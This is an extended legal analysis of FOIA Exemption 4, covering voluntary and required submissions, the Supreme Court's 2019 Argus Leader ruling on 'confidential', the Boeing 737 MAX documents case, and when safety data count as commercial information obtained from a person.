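The most difficult cases involve an agency that requests information without invoking its power to require it. The 2009 guide describes one such case, *In Defense of Animals v. HHS* (2001), in which the Department of Health and Human Services had sent a grant recipient a letter that "merely requested" information. The agency said it had not relied on any legal authority and intended no threat. The Washington trial court ignored the agency's intentions, as Edwards had instructed, and found that a regulation already gave the agency a right of access to grant recipients' documents. The letter was enough to exercise that right, so the submission was required.

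This seems to conflict with *Critical Mass*, where the NRC also had power to obtain what it received. One possible distinction is that the NRC would have had to take a further step, such as adopting a rule or issuing a subpoena, while a regulation already bound the grant recipient when the letter arrived.

A threat that rests on no existing legal duty does not make a submission mandatory. A company may send data because it fears a new regulation or hopes for favourable treatment, but neither motive creates a legal obligation. In a 1993 New Jersey case, a company gave tax officials documents at a meeting about its tax status, and the requester argued that these were required because the company stood to benefit. The court disagreed because no statute, regulation or written order required them.

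Courts disagree about whether information provided during an investigation was submitted voluntarily. A Texas court in 1998 treated Shell Oil's submission as voluntary because the company had given inspectors everything they wanted before any subpoena or warrant. A New Jersey court in 2007 found a submission involuntary whether or not the agency needed a warrant to collect the information. A Missouri court held in 1996 that documents supplied under a subpoena were submitted voluntarily, partly because the company could have challenged the subpoena and would probably have won. The reasoning about the company's likely success resembles Edwards's later ruling on unenforceable demands. But if being able to challenge a subpoena were enough, almost every submission under subpoena would be voluntary.

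### Extra material and mixed documents

Courts can treat some parts of a submission as voluntary and others as required. In *Parker v. Bureau of Land Management* (2001), the regulations listed what an applicant for a pipeline route had to provide, then described what the applicant "may submit" to assist the agency. The disputed information was not on the mandatory list, so the court treated it as voluntary. In a 2004 case, an agency could require a nominee for office to describe his severance agreements but not to provide copies, so the copies he provided were voluntary.

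The 2009 guide describes two rulings that treated some information in a contract proposal as required and some as voluntary. In one, the bidder had to state its actual overhead rates, but the solicitation did not mention the rate ceilings that an official asked for during negotiations. The court held that the rates were required and the ceilings were voluntary. In the other, the solicitation said that a proposal "must" contain some items and "should" contain others. Rebates and incentives were not on the "must" list, so the court held that they were voluntary, even though they might have made the bid more attractive.

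Because of these distinctions, a case can depend on the evidence of how the agency received the documents. One Washington judge refused to rule for the Air Force in 1999 because its sworn statement did not explain how it had received them. Another applied the stricter test in 2007 because neither side had offered evidence on this point.

### The rule as a procedure

The following steps combine the 1993 guidance with the D.C. Circuit's 2001 ruling:

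1. Divide the submission into separate items of information.
2. For each item, look for a legal power to require it, including a condition attached to a contract, licence or other benefit. If there is none, the item is voluntary.
3. Check whether the agency used that power, through a standing rule, a mandatory form or a request to this company. If it did not, the item is voluntary.
4. Check whether the agency could have enforced the demand. If it could not, treat the item as voluntary. Otherwise it is required.

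Suppose a dairy applies for a federal loan. The regulations require three years of earnings statements and, if a loan officer asks for them, customer contracts. According to the form, applicants "may" also attach a market study. The dairy sends its earnings statements, a market study, and an unrequested engineer's report on its refrigerators. A loan officer then writes, "Please send your three largest customer contracts," and the dairy sends them.

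The earnings statements are required, although the dairy did not have to seek a loan. The market study and the engineer's report are voluntary. The contracts are probably required even though the officer's letter said "please", because the letter triggered an existing duty. If the agency had needed OMB's approval to collect the earnings statements and had never obtained it, the dairy could argue that they were voluntary too. Until 2019, Buckley's rule would have applied to the voluntary items, and the National Parks test would have applied to the required ones.

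### Other circuits

Outside Washington, most appeals courts avoided deciding whether to adopt the distinction. The Tenth Circuit, which covers several western states, came closest. In 2001, it said the "first step" in the analysis was to decide whether a submission was voluntary, but both sides agreed that the submission in that case was involuntary, so the court never applied the rule for voluntary submissions. The Ninth Circuit, on the west coast, and the Fourth, which includes Virginia, decided cases on other grounds. Some trial judges were sceptical, and one in California wrote in 2002 that the rule was "not consistent" with Ninth Circuit law.

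Restani did not adopt it either, because neither side had asked the court to. Classifying Wachovia's exhibit as voluntary still decided the case, because it removed the National Parks presumption against impairment. The court accepted that banks would withhold such details in future if the names became public, so Wachovia's client list stayed secret under the older test.

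## What "confidential" has meant since the Supreme Court's 2019 decision

The distinction between voluntary and required submissions lost most of its importance on 24 June 2019, when the Supreme Court decided *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case about grocery store sales. The Court rejected the National Parks test, under which an agency had to show that disclosure was likely to cause harm, and applied to all submissions a standard close to the one Buckley had written for voluntary ones.

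### Food-stamp sales at 321,000 stores

The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) for five years of data on the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps. It wanted every participating store's name, address and yearly total of benefits redeemed. USDA released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 stores but withheld the yearly totals.

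USDA first relied mainly on a statute that protects some SNAP records. The trial court accepted this argument in 2012, but the Eighth Circuit, the regional appeals court, reversed in 2014. USDA then argued under Exemption 4 that disclosure would probably cause the stores substantial competitive harm. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* describes the two-day nonjury trial that followed. Representatives of three store chains and an officer of a grocers' association testified that retailers customarily keep such figures confidential. USDA offered no specific evidence about other stores' practices. The judge found the predicted harm speculative and ordered USDA to release the data.

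USDA decided not to appeal, so the Food Marketing Institute, a trade association for grocers, joined the case to appeal instead. USDA promised to withhold the data in the meantime. The Institute asked the Eighth Circuit to abandon the competitive-harm test and use the ordinary meaning of "confidential". The court refused in *Argus Leader Media v. Food Marketing Institute* (2018), where Judge Kelly wrote that annual totals were not specific enough to reveal much about a store's profit margins, inventory or marketing strategy. She also found no meaningful evidence that retailers would leave the programme if the figures became public.

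The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's case page, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The majority held that the lower courts had applied the wrong legal test, not that they had misjudged the evidence of harm.

### The majority's reasoning

Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, began with the ordinary meaning of "confidential" when Congress enacted FOIA in 1966. A Webster's dictionary of the period defined it as "private" or "secret". Neither the dictionaries nor the early cases mentioned substantial competitive harm. Judge Tamm had drawn that requirement from selected parts of the legislative history, and Gorsuch objected that a court should not use such material to change the meaning of clear text.

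The newspaper offered three arguments for keeping the result of *National Parks* even if its reasoning was wrong:

- It argued that "confidential commercial information" was an established legal phrase, limited to information whose release would cause substantial competitive harm. Gorsuch replied that the phrase does not appear in Exemption 4 and that the newspaper had made it by rearranging the words.
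- It argued that Congress had accepted the test by using similar wording in later statutes. Gorsuch answered that later statutes reveal nothing about what Congress meant in 1966.
- It argued that courts should read FOIA's exemptions narrowly. Gorsuch wrote that an exemption deserves a "fair reading", and that a court may not add limits that the text does not contain.

Gorsuch also used *Critical Mass* as evidence against *National Parks*. In that 1992 case, the D.C. Circuit kept the harm test for required submissions but adopted what he called "a much more traditional understanding" of "confidential" for voluntary ones. He saw no persuasive reason to give one statutory term "two such radically different constructions". His textual point is hard to answer, because "confidential" appears once in Exemption 4 and nothing around it distinguishes voluntary from required submissions. Buckley had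 defended the distinction by appealing to the exemption's purpose.

Gorsuch drew two possible conditions for confidentiality from the dictionaries. The first is that the person who shares the information customarily keeps it private, or at least closely held. The second is that the recipient gives some assurance of keeping it secret. Gorsuch treated the first as essential, since information that its owner shares freely can hardly be confidential. The stores met it because they disclosed the figures only to small groups of employees. They also met the second because USDA had long promised in its regulations to keep the figures private, so the Court did not decide whether a submitter always needs such a promise.

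The Court held that information is confidential "at least where" its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy. This combination is sufficient, but the words "at least" leave open whether private information can qualify without an assurance. The government had proposed a broader rule. According to Department of Justice training slides (2023), it told the Court that information could be confidential either because the submitter would not customarily release it or because the agency received it in confidence. Under the Court's opinion, a promise of secrecy cannot protect information that the submitter shares freely.

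### Breyer's partial dissent

Justice Stephen Breyer agreed that the *National Parks* test demanded too much, but he would still have required that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests. He was joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor and by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had written the *Critical Mass* dissent.

Breyer's main argument, quoted in the food publication The Counter, was that FOIA's purpose is to "give the public access to information it cannot otherwise obtain", so a company's habit of keeping something secret cannot be enough to justify withholding it. He also described FOIA as a tool for examining the relationship between government and business, and did not want it to be unavailable whenever the two preferred secrecy. Fenster points out in *Court gives broad meaning to "confidential" in FOIA exemption* that the dissent also relied on the Court's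 earlier statements that exemptions should be narrow, while the majority considered only the text.

Breyer was probably right about the consequences. The SNAP totals stayed secret even though two courts had found the evidence of harm inadequate. Varadarajan (2024), in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, argues that the ruling has made it easier for firms to hide damaging information, but sees two later appellate decisions as a way to limit the effect. The majority had the better argument about the meaning of "confidential", because people ordinarily call information confidential without asking whether its release would hurt anyone. The case did not involve the separate harm requirement that Congress added in 2016, because the newspaper had made its request years earlier.

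### Proving that information is private

Every submitter must now meet the condition that once applied only to those who volunteered information, and courts have had to decide what evidence is enough. The Department of Justice's current guide to the Act lists the factors they consider: whether the company restricts access internally, marks documents as restricted, requires confidentiality agreements, and has already let the information become public. No single factor is essential. In 2022, a federal court in California accepted that a user guide was confidential although nobody had signed a nondisclosure agreement, because nothing in the record suggested that the company treated it otherwise. In 2021, the trial court in Washington rejected a claim that a business's street address was confidential, because the business had published it on its website.

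Courts also expect sworn evidence. In a 2021 case about wildlife records, the government relied on companies' written objections to disclosure, but the Washington court refused to consider most of them because the companies had not made them under penalty of perjury. The same year, the Tenth Circuit rejected a FOIA officer's statement because it consisted almost entirely of hearsay. An agency may therefore lose unless the company supplies a witness who knows how it handles the document.

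In *Argus Leader*, a few witnesses described the custom of an industry with hundreds of thousands of stores. The Justice Department therefore advises agencies that they may rely on industry representatives, especially when there are too many submitters to ask individually. But the Washington court held in 2022 that an agency's own impressions of how an industry viewed some information did not prove that the information's owners kept it private. In another case that year, the court made the Army contact individual copyright holders. These rulings are consistent with Judge Edwards's approach in the airbag case.

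In *Energy and Policy Institute v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee and three other states, considered how widely a company can share information before it stops being confidential. A watchdog group had asked the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity company subject to FOIA, for its correspondence with two industry groups coordinated by the law firm McGuireWoods. Judge Larsen held that the firm's legal updates were still confidential after it had sent them to the groups' members. The groups had eight and sixteen corporate members, and both had confidentiality rules. She contrasted this with a 2021 case in which information had lost its confidentiality because it had gone to 265,000 families.

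Larsen reached a different result for the names of one group's current members, because the group displayed their logos on its home page. On the insurance policy, the watchdog pointed out that the insurer had published sample policies and that state regulators had disclosed similar ones, but Larsen found that those policies did not reveal how the insurer had priced TVA's own risks. Edwards had treated Toyota's airbag data the same way.

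### What counts as an assurance

In guidance issued in October 2019, the Justice Department told agencies to stop using the competitive-harm test and, because the law was uncertain, to consider both conditions Gorsuch had described. An assurance can be express or implied. An agency can give an express assurance in a letter to the company, a notice on its website or a regulation, as USDA had done.

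For implied assurances, the department borrowed from *Department of Justice v. Landano* (1993), a Supreme Court case about FBI sources. The government wanted courts to presume that every source in a criminal investigation had spoken in confidence, but the Court refused because sources provide everything from routine facts to extremely sensitive ones. It allowed courts to infer confidentiality from narrower circumstances, such as the type of crime and the source's relation to it. It also held that people can speak in confidence even if they know a limited number of others will hear what they said, as long as they do not expect the government to publish it indiscriminately.

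For business information, the department mainly considers how the agency has treated similar information and how it treats the related programme. A long history of protecting a type of record can amount to an implied promise of secrecy. Without an express promise, a company should not normally expect secrecy for a type of record that the agency has released before. The department says a company will also often have a weak claim to secrecy for the prices the government pays for goods and services, since these reveal what the government itself has done.

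An agency can also give the opposite of an assurance. If it notifies companies that it will publish what they send, the department considers that the information loses its confidential character when they submit it. The Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide* turns this into three questions:

1. Does the submitter customarily keep the information private or closely held? If not, it is not confidential.
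2. Did the government expressly or implicitly assure the submitter of confidentiality? If so, the information is confidential.
3. If there was no assurance, did the government indicate when it received the information that it would disclose it? If not, the information is confidential. If so, it is not, unless other factors outweigh the notice.

The guidance tells agencies to consider both conditions, but under the third question a submitter does not strictly need an assurance. If the agency has been silent, the submitter's own practice is enough. This is a reasonable reading of *Argus Leader*, but the Supreme Court did not adopt it.

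### Cases on each side

Most trial-court rulings in Washington agree with that reading. In *Gellman v. DHS* (2020), the court treated the absence of an express assurance as only one factor. *Multiple Post-Argus Decisions Hold No “Assurance of Confidentiality” Required*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the court declined to require an assurance in every case when the *Washington Post* sued the Small Business Administration the same year. In *Naumes v. Department of the Army* (2022), the court wrote that the D.C. Circuit does not make an assurance a separate part of the test. The judges reasoned that *Critical Mass* never required an assurance and remains binding on them.

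Support for strictly requiring an assurance is weaker. In *American Small Business League v. Department of Defense* (2019), a California court assumed without deciding that the companies needed an assurance, then found an implied one. In a 2020 case against the Commerce Department, a Washington judge also assumed that the exemption required an assurance, express or implied. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. Customs and Border Protection* (2019), a Washington court took a middle position. It called the assurance a "potential additional requirement" and held that, if the requirement applies, those who oppose disclosure must offer at least some evidence that the agency gave an assurance.

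Courts have agreed more readily about notices of disclosure. In June 2020, a California court found that the Labor Department's stated intention to post information online settled whether it was confidential. A New York court ruled similarly in 2021 on animal dealers' records, because the agencies had publicly said they would not keep them confidential. The court said it was joining a "growing chorus" of such opinions.

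Some courts have found a warning in much vaguer language. In *Public Justice Foundation v. Farm Service Agency* (2021), a loan application mentioned FOIA and the Privacy Act, a law on personal records. A California court read this as a warning that the government would disclose the information in some circumstances, and found no assurance of confidentiality. This seems too strict, because a form that mentions FOIA also alerts the applicant to Exemption 4, which is part of FOIA. If mentioning FOIA were enough to defeat a claim of confidentiality, many standard government forms would do so.

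The newest appellate rulings have not settled whether an assurance is necessary. The Ninth Circuit (2025) ordered the Labor Department to release reports on the make-up of federal contractors' workforces because the reports were not commercial. That was the only Exemption 4 ruling in the survey of notable decisions in *FOIA Court Case Update* (Heise and Huff, 2026). In the TVA case of May 2026, Larsen wrote that private treatment is necessary and that private treatment and an assurance are together sufficient, but left "for another day" whether private treatment is enough without an assurance. TVA had signed confidentiality agreements with everyone concerned, so the answer could not have changed the result.

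### The Boeing 737 MAX documents

The D.C. Circuit applied the new definition to safety data in 2023, in a case involving the Boeing 737 MAX. On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX crashed after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Five months later, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model and, after a twenty-month review, concluded that most of the causes involved software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

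Boeing had written MCAS because the plane's larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wings, which could make it stall in some conditions. A single faulty sensor reading could trigger the software repeatedly and push the nose down. Boeing had assured the FAA that MCAS would operate only during one unusual manoeuvre, and pilots' manuals contained nothing about it. Boeing later admitted, in an agreement with prosecutors, that an employee had discovered the assurance was untrue and that the company had not corrected it.

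Boeing changed the software, hardware and manuals and proposed new pilot training. The FAA let the plane return to service in November 2020 and published a summary of its review. Flyers Rights Education Fund, a passengers' group, had meanwhile requested the documents the FAA was relying on. The agency found more than a hundred and withheld or redacted most of them under Exemption 4. The group sued, and the trial court ruled for the FAA in 2021. Six aviation safety experts supported the group on appeal.

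Judge David Tatel wrote for a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023). Flyers Rights conceded that Boeing customarily kept the information private, the condition that *Argus Leader* had made essential. It argued that Boeing could not reasonably expect secrecy after the FAA had explicitly said the information would become public. The FAA agreed with that principle but denied making any such statement. Flyers Rights did not argue that a submitter always needs an assurance of secrecy.

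The group relied on four statements by the FAA and two by Boeing. The FAA's head had told a House committee that "transparency, open and honest communication" were among the keys to restoring public trust. Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen on this subject". Tatel held that these general promises were far from an explicit commitment to release the disputed documents. FAA policy also forbade staff to release an applicant's proprietary data without written permission, so Boeing had good reason to expect secrecy. This reading of the statements is sensible, but it means that a company can promise the public openness about a safety failure and still keep its technical evidence confidential.

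The group's second argument concerned four documents that contained the FAA's own comments. It wanted the court to treat such comments as the agency's own information, and so outside the exemption, if they analysed or substantially reworked what a company had provided. Tatel declined to adopt that rule. In his view, the exemption depended on whether the comments would reveal information that Boeing had provided, and an FAA official had sworn that they would. Tatel added that an agency can sometimes publish its analysis without exposing the underlying data, and must explain why if it says it cannot.

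The group also argued that the documents showing how Boeing met the safety regulations were a form of secret law. Courts do not allow agencies to regulate through rules they hide from the public, but no court had used that principle to limit Exemption 4. Tatel did not have to decide whether it could limit the exemption, because Boeing's methods did not bind anyone else. Boeing had developed them specifically for the 737 MAX, and nothing required the FAA to accept them for another aircraft.

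Finally, the group argued that the FAA could have released more of each document. Once an agency proves that a record contains exempt material, courts presume that it has released whatever it reasonably can, and the group offered no evidence to rebut this. The FAA's evidence was also fairly detailed. A Boeing paralegal had sworn that even the tables of contents would give competitors a "roadmap" to the company's methods. The FAA had reviewed Boeing's objections itself and rejected some, which Boeing then withdrew, and the FAA released the material. It had withheld two sets of its own comments completely but released two others with redactions, which suggested to Tatel that it could tell which comments could be partly released and which could not.

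The opinion recounts Boeing's deception of the FAA at length, but that history did not affect the result. Under the test for confidentiality, it makes no difference how much the public would learn about the safety of a plane or the quality of the FAA's review. The older law might have led to the same outcome, because Boeing and the FAA both argued that disclosure would harm the company's competitive position. But the documents were probably required submissions, since Boeing had to show compliance to get its plane certified. If so, the FAA would have had to prove that harm, or another that the National Parks test recognised, which it did not have to do in 2023 to establish confidentiality.

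### What remains of the voluntary-submission test

The D.C. Circuit's 1992 test, set out in *Critical Mass*, remains in use. In the 2019 customs case, the trial court reasoned that *Critical Mass* and the decisions applying it now supply the framework for involuntary as well as voluntary submissions. Public Citizen wrote in a 2026 brief that the Labor Department agreed with its client that *Critical Mass* sets the standard for confidentiality, but the two sides disagreed about whose practice counts. The department argued that the court in *Critical Mass* had considered how utilities other than the submitter treated the reports. Public Citizen replied that this discussion came from an earlier opinion that the full court had set aside.

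As a result, the rulings on what "voluntary" means matter much less. The airbag manufacturers would no longer need to show that NHTSA had failed to get approval for its questions. A dairy's required earnings statements and its optional market study are now subject to the same test. In August 2026, the Washington trial court upheld secrecy for documents that Tyson Foods had submitted to get approval for a climate-friendly beef label, according to LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026). Such documents would probably have counted as required under the Justice Department's 1993 guidance, but a company that submits them can now use the standard that Buckley reserved for voluntary submissions.

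Companies that volunteer information have therefore lost an advantage over other companies, but their protection has stayed about the same. They would have less protection than in 1992 if a court decided that an assurance of privacy is always necessary, because Buckley's test did not require one. INPO would have been protected under either rule because it had the NRC's written agreement.

Voluntariness still matters most when a company is seeking such an agreement. A company with no duty to submit a document can withhold it until the agency promises confidentiality, while one that must file has little to bargain with. The court in the customs case suggested that this might be why the Supreme Court left the question open, since agencies often give no assurance when they compel a submission. A continuing voluntary exchange may also help prove an implied assurance if the agency has consistently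 kept earlier documents private. A prediction that disclosure would make companies stop cooperating can matter under the separate harm requirement, and it is more credible when they are free to stop.

A company's choice whether to submit information also matters when an agency announces that it will publish what it receives. A company that is legally required to file will probably lose any claim of confidentiality, but one that files voluntarily can read the notice and decide not to submit the document.

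## Whether safety information is "commercial" and "obtained from a person"

Even if a company guards a document carefully and the agency promises in writing to keep it secret, Exemption 4 protects the information only if it is commercial or financial and the agency obtained it from someone outside the federal government. These conditions got little attention under the National Parks test, when parties mostly argued about competitive harm. Varadarajan observes that courts tended to define "commercial" broadly and rather circularly, as anything in which the submitter had a commercial interest. Since 2019, when the Supreme Court made confidentiality easier to prove, some courts have read "commercial" more strictly.

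### Why the nuclear safety reports were commercial

In the 1987 appeal over the INPO reports, the requester conceded that the NRC had obtained the reports from a person, and the NRC conceded that they were not financial. The remaining question was whether they were commercial. INPO was a non-profit body that wrote the reports to make plants safer.

The D.C. Circuit answered the question in two paragraphs. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the trial court that the utilities sold electricity for profit, and that revealing how their plants ran "could materially affect their profitability in multiple ways". INPO's non-profit status did not matter, because information can be commercial even if the body that gathers it has no commercial motive. The exemption also covers information about someone other than the provider. Ginsburg compared the reports with the clinical study data in *Public Citizen*,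 a 1983 case involving makers of lenses implanted in the eye. Those companies had a commercial interest in their health and safety data because it would help them win approval to sell the lenses. News of safety problems at nuclear plants could likewise affect the fortunes of the utilities and of the vendors whose equipment INPO appraised.

The full court set aside the 1987 decision in 1992 but agreed that the reports were commercial.

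Ginsburg's reasoning depends heavily on what disclosure might do to a company. If a possible loss of profit is enough to make information commercial, almost any unflattering secret a business holds qualifies. Some later judges reasoned this way. According to the Department of Justice's guide, a Washington trial court in 2015 protected the names of companies in a pilot security programme because releasing them could affect those companies commercially or financially.

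### The execution-drug suppliers

In July 2019, the Justice Department announced that it would resume federal executions, using the drug pentobarbital. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked the Bureau of Prisons for its records on buying the drug. The Bureau withheld the names of the companies that supplied and tested it, along with contract terms, such as quantities and expiry dates, that might identify them. It argued that companies faced harassment and lost business when they were identified.

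The trial court accepted that argument, but Judge Pillard rejected it in the D.C. Circuit's *CREW v. DOJ* (2023). CREW did not dispute that the names were secret, so the only question about them was whether they were "commercial". Pillard held that commercial harm from disclosure does not, by itself, make information commercial. In the statute, "commercial" describes the information. Exemptions 6 and 7, which cover personal privacy and law enforcement, expressly direct agencies to consider the consequences of disclosure, but this part of Exemption 4 does not. The information must be commercial "in and of itself", meaning that it concerns the exchange of goods or services or making a profit, and a tenuous or indirect connection to these is not enough.

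The Bureau had claimed at oral argument that the exemption covered any confidential information whose release could have commercial consequences, good or bad. Pillard objected that this would turn public scrutiny into a reason for secrecy, and that an agency and a contractor could hide almost anything controversial by agreeing to keep it secret. She also doubted the Bureau's evidence, because some companies had left the market for noncommercial reasons, such as a Danish manufacturer that opposed the death penalty.

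The Bureau also warned that publicity was making the drug harder to buy. Pillard answered that the text of Exemption 4 does not mention the government's interests, and that Congress could pass a secrecy law for execution suppliers, as several states have. Buckley's 1992 opinion had justified protecting volunteered information largely by the government's need for it. The two opinions are compatible if that need bears only on whether information is confidential. But an agency cannot show that a record is commercial by predicting that companies will stop sending such records.

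Pillard sent the case back for more evidence instead of ordering the Bureau to release the names, and she left open whether a company's name could ever be commercial. Judge Sentelle, who agreed only with the result, thought that the identity of a party to a contract might qualify, since a contract to supply drugs concerns an exchange of goods. His argument is good, because courts have long treated customer lists as commercial and it is hard to see why a list of suppliers should be different.

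### What happened to the older safety cases

The Bureau relied on the 1987 ruling and its language about the utilities' commercial fortunes. Pillard replied that the court had mentioned harm to those fortunes only to confirm that the information was commercial, which was already clear from the information itself. As she described it, the D.C. Circuit had examined the "character of the information" in the INPO reports: details of plant operations, appraisals of vendors' products, and descriptions of health and safety problems. She still treated both the INPO reports and the lens data as examples of commercial information, in a category that includes a firm's data on its product's "favorable or unfavorable attributes".

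This is a generous account of the earlier opinion. Ginsburg used the phrase about character when explaining why INPO's non-profit status did not matter. All three descriptions that Pillard quoted come from sentences about how disclosure could affect a company's profits or fortunes.

A report on how a power plant runs describes the production of what the utility sells, so it fits Pillard's definition without any mention of harm. Safety data of this kind therefore remain commercial, but for a different reason. An agency now has to connect the record to a product or service and can't rely instead on evidence that the record would bring bad publicity.

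### The contractors' workforce reports

Most federal contractors with fifty or more employees used to report to the Labor Department each year how many people they employed in each of ten broad job categories, by sex and by race or ethnicity. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a news organisation, requested several years of these reports. The department withheld more than 16,000 of them after the contractors objected.

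In the Ninth Circuit's *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), Judge Johnstone drew on *CREW* and described two ways information can be commercial. It can be commercial because it was made to be bought and sold, as a market report is, or because it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. The workforce reports were not commercial in either way.

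The department's best example was Allied Universal, the country's largest provider of security guards. The company sells hours of guarding, so the number of guards it employs affects how many hours it can sell. Johnstone replied that the hours it can sell also depend on factors such as the guards' schedules, which the reports did not cover, and that overheads and other costs affect the business too. Several years of such data did not make the connection more direct. He gave a similar answer to DHL, the logistics company, which argued that a diverse workforce helped it innovate and recruit.

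The trial judge had also ordered disclosure, but on the ground that the reports had no commercial value and their release would not harm the contractors' ability to compete. Johnstone rejected that requirement, reasoning that commercial repercussions are neither necessary nor sufficient to make information commercial. A company can therefore claim the exemption for an old test report without showing that a competitor would want it. Johnstone also listed documentation of products' health and safety experience among the kinds of information that describe goods being sold, so the ruling gives requesters little help with ordinary product safety data.

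The decision took effect on 29 December 2025, when the court issued its mandate, according to a note by the law firm Seyfarth, *Federal Contractor EEO-1 Reports Set for February Release After FOIA Litigation* (2026). The Department of Labor (2026) released the five test companies' reports on 11 February and another 16,771 reports two weeks later. A dispute over companies that the department did not consider federal contractors was still pending in the trial court.

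### Accidents, complaints and compliance records

Some records of problems at a business do not describe its product or service. In a 1998 case cited in the Department of Justice's guide, the *Chicago Tribune* sought records of medical emergencies on airline flights. A court in Illinois held that the records were not commercial because the emergencies were chance events that occurred in the air and did not arise naturally from the business of flying passengers.

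It is less clear whether customer complaints are commercial. Varadarajan notes that in 2021 a New York court held that complaints about Juul e-cigarettes were not, rejecting the argument that relating to commerce was enough. That is hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's view that data on a product's unfavourable attributes are commercial. A complaint that a device made someone ill is direct evidence of how the product performs, so a court in Washington, D.C. might well treat it as commercial.

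Courts have also disagreed about compliance programmes, which companies use to make sure their staff obey the law. A Washington judge held in 2018 that a company had a commercial interest in information about how it set up its programme. In 2021, a New York judge ruled the opposite way in a case about Volkswagen, because the agency had not shown that the details were intertwined with commercial information such as sales figures. The material in that case included training documents, disciplinary processes and internal analysis of misconduct. The Washington ruling came before *CREW*, and the New York judge's approach is closer to the test the D.C. Circuit now applies.

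Judge Howell anticipated part of *CREW* in her 2013 ruling on Pfizer's and Purdue Pharma's reports. She rejected the argument that a company has a commercial interest in every record relating to its business. She accepted that news of a closed investigation could embarrass a company, but held that damage to its reputation did not make the information commercial.

### What counts as "obtained from a person"

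The Administrative Procedure Act defines a "person" as an individual, partnership, corporation, association, or public or private organisation other than an agency. Courts have applied the term to banks, state governments, tribes and agencies of foreign governments. A company, its trade association and an outside laboratory can all be persons, and each can supply information about somebody else's business.

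The source of the information matters more than the author of the document. According to the Department of Justice's *Smolen v. FAA* (2023), a summary of a New York ruling, the court reasoned that Exemption 4 refers to "information" and not to documents. An agency can therefore write a document that contains exempt information. In the case about the pilot security programme, the companies' names appeared in emails between government staff, but the court held that the agency had obtained them from the companies. A California court reached a similar result in 2003 for information agency staff had gathered by interviewing power companies' employees. In 2000, a federal appeals court accepted that a ratio could qualify because an agency had calculated it from figures employers supplied.

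An agency's own tests are different. In *Consumers Union v. VA* (1969), a consumer organisation sought the results of hearing aid tests that Veterans Administration staff had run with their own expertise and equipment. The New York court held that the agency had obtained only the hearing aids from outside, and that the test data were its own.

The Ninth Circuit took a broader view in *Lion Raisins v. USDA* (2004). Department of Agriculture inspectors at a raisin plant had recorded the weight, colour, size, sugar content and moisture of the fruit. The court held that these observations met the requirement, although government employees had made them.

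These decisions are hard to reconcile because government staff measured a private company's goods in both. One possible distinction is that the raisin inspectors recorded facts about a company's stock inside its own plant, while the hearing-aid testers produced new performance data in a government facility. But a company supplied the goods tested in both cases, and a court could describe almost any measurement as information already in the goods. The 1969 ruling seems closer to the exemption's wording. Neither decision binds courts in Washington, so the question remains open there, including for government evaluations of AI models.

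### Audits, conclusions and negotiated terms

Agencies often combine a company's information with their own analysis. In *Gulf & Western Industries v. United States* (1979), the D.C. Circuit allowed an agency to redact its own audit report because the deleted passages would have revealed data that a contractor had supplied. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. HHS* (1999), a federal trial court in Washington, D.C. refused to protect a government audit because it was the government's own analysis rather than just a summary or reworking of what outsiders had provided.

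The *Philadelphia Newspapers* ruling became less useful to requesters after the D.C. Circuit decided *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023), the Boeing 737 MAX case. Judge Tatel refused to treat an agency's analysis differently from a summary, so an original and critical finding can stay secret if a reader could use it to work out the company's data. An Oregon court used similar reasoning in 2007, finding that the government's research relied too heavily on a mining submitter's data to be truly independent.

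The agency has to prove that the information was "obtained from a person". In 2013, a Washington judge criticised the Federal Communications Commission for failing to explain how every part of a document written by its own staff could have come from a company. In 2015, another Washington judge ordered the Treasury to revise its Vaughn index because it did not show which information had come from outside and which the department had generated.

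Agreements between a company and an agency raise the same problem. A New York court held in 2016 that the terms of immigration detention contracts were not obtained from a person, because the government had negotiated and agreed to them. But a Washington court held in 2002 that a negotiated royalty rate could qualify, because the company holding the licence had to provide the information in the first place. A company that volunteers data under a written agreement therefore cannot assume that Exemption 4 protects the agreement as well as the data.

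Information that fails this element may still be exempt under Exemption 5, which covers internal government memoranda and includes a limited privilege for commercial information that the government generates itself. The Supreme Court recognised that privilege in 1979 for information produced while awarding a contract. The privilege protects the government's interests, so a company cannot count on it.

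### A report that has to be divided

Suppose a manufacturer of electric bicycles volunteers its private records of battery fires to a safety agency. The agency buys two of the bicycles from a shop, tests their batteries in its own laboratory, and writes a report. The two elements would probably apply to the report as follows:

| Part of the report | Commercial and obtained from a person? | Reason |
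|---|---|---|
| List of fires by battery model, copied from the company's records | Yes | The company supplied it, and it describes how the product performs. |
| Temperatures from the agency's laboratory tests | Probably not | The agency produced the data from bicycles that anyone could buy. |
| Fire rate that the agency calculated from the company's fire and sales figures | Yes, if it would reveal those figures | The agency did the calculation, but a reader might be able to reverse it. |
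| Conclusion that the company warned its customers too late | No, except for details that reveal the company's records | The agency reached the conclusion itself. |
| Account of a rider's heart attack, unrelated to the bicycle | Probably not | The event happened during use of the product but does not describe it. |

The agency would have to release any parts that no exemption covered and that it could reasonably separate from the rest, but it would not have to publish meaningless fragments. In the 737 MAX case, the FAA's witness swore that finer redactions would expose only single or partial sentences that made no sense out of context, and the D.C. Circuit accepted the FAA's evidence. Agency staff can make separation easier by putting a company's data in an appendix and writing conclusions that do not reveal the figures.

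### Test results, incident narratives and near misses

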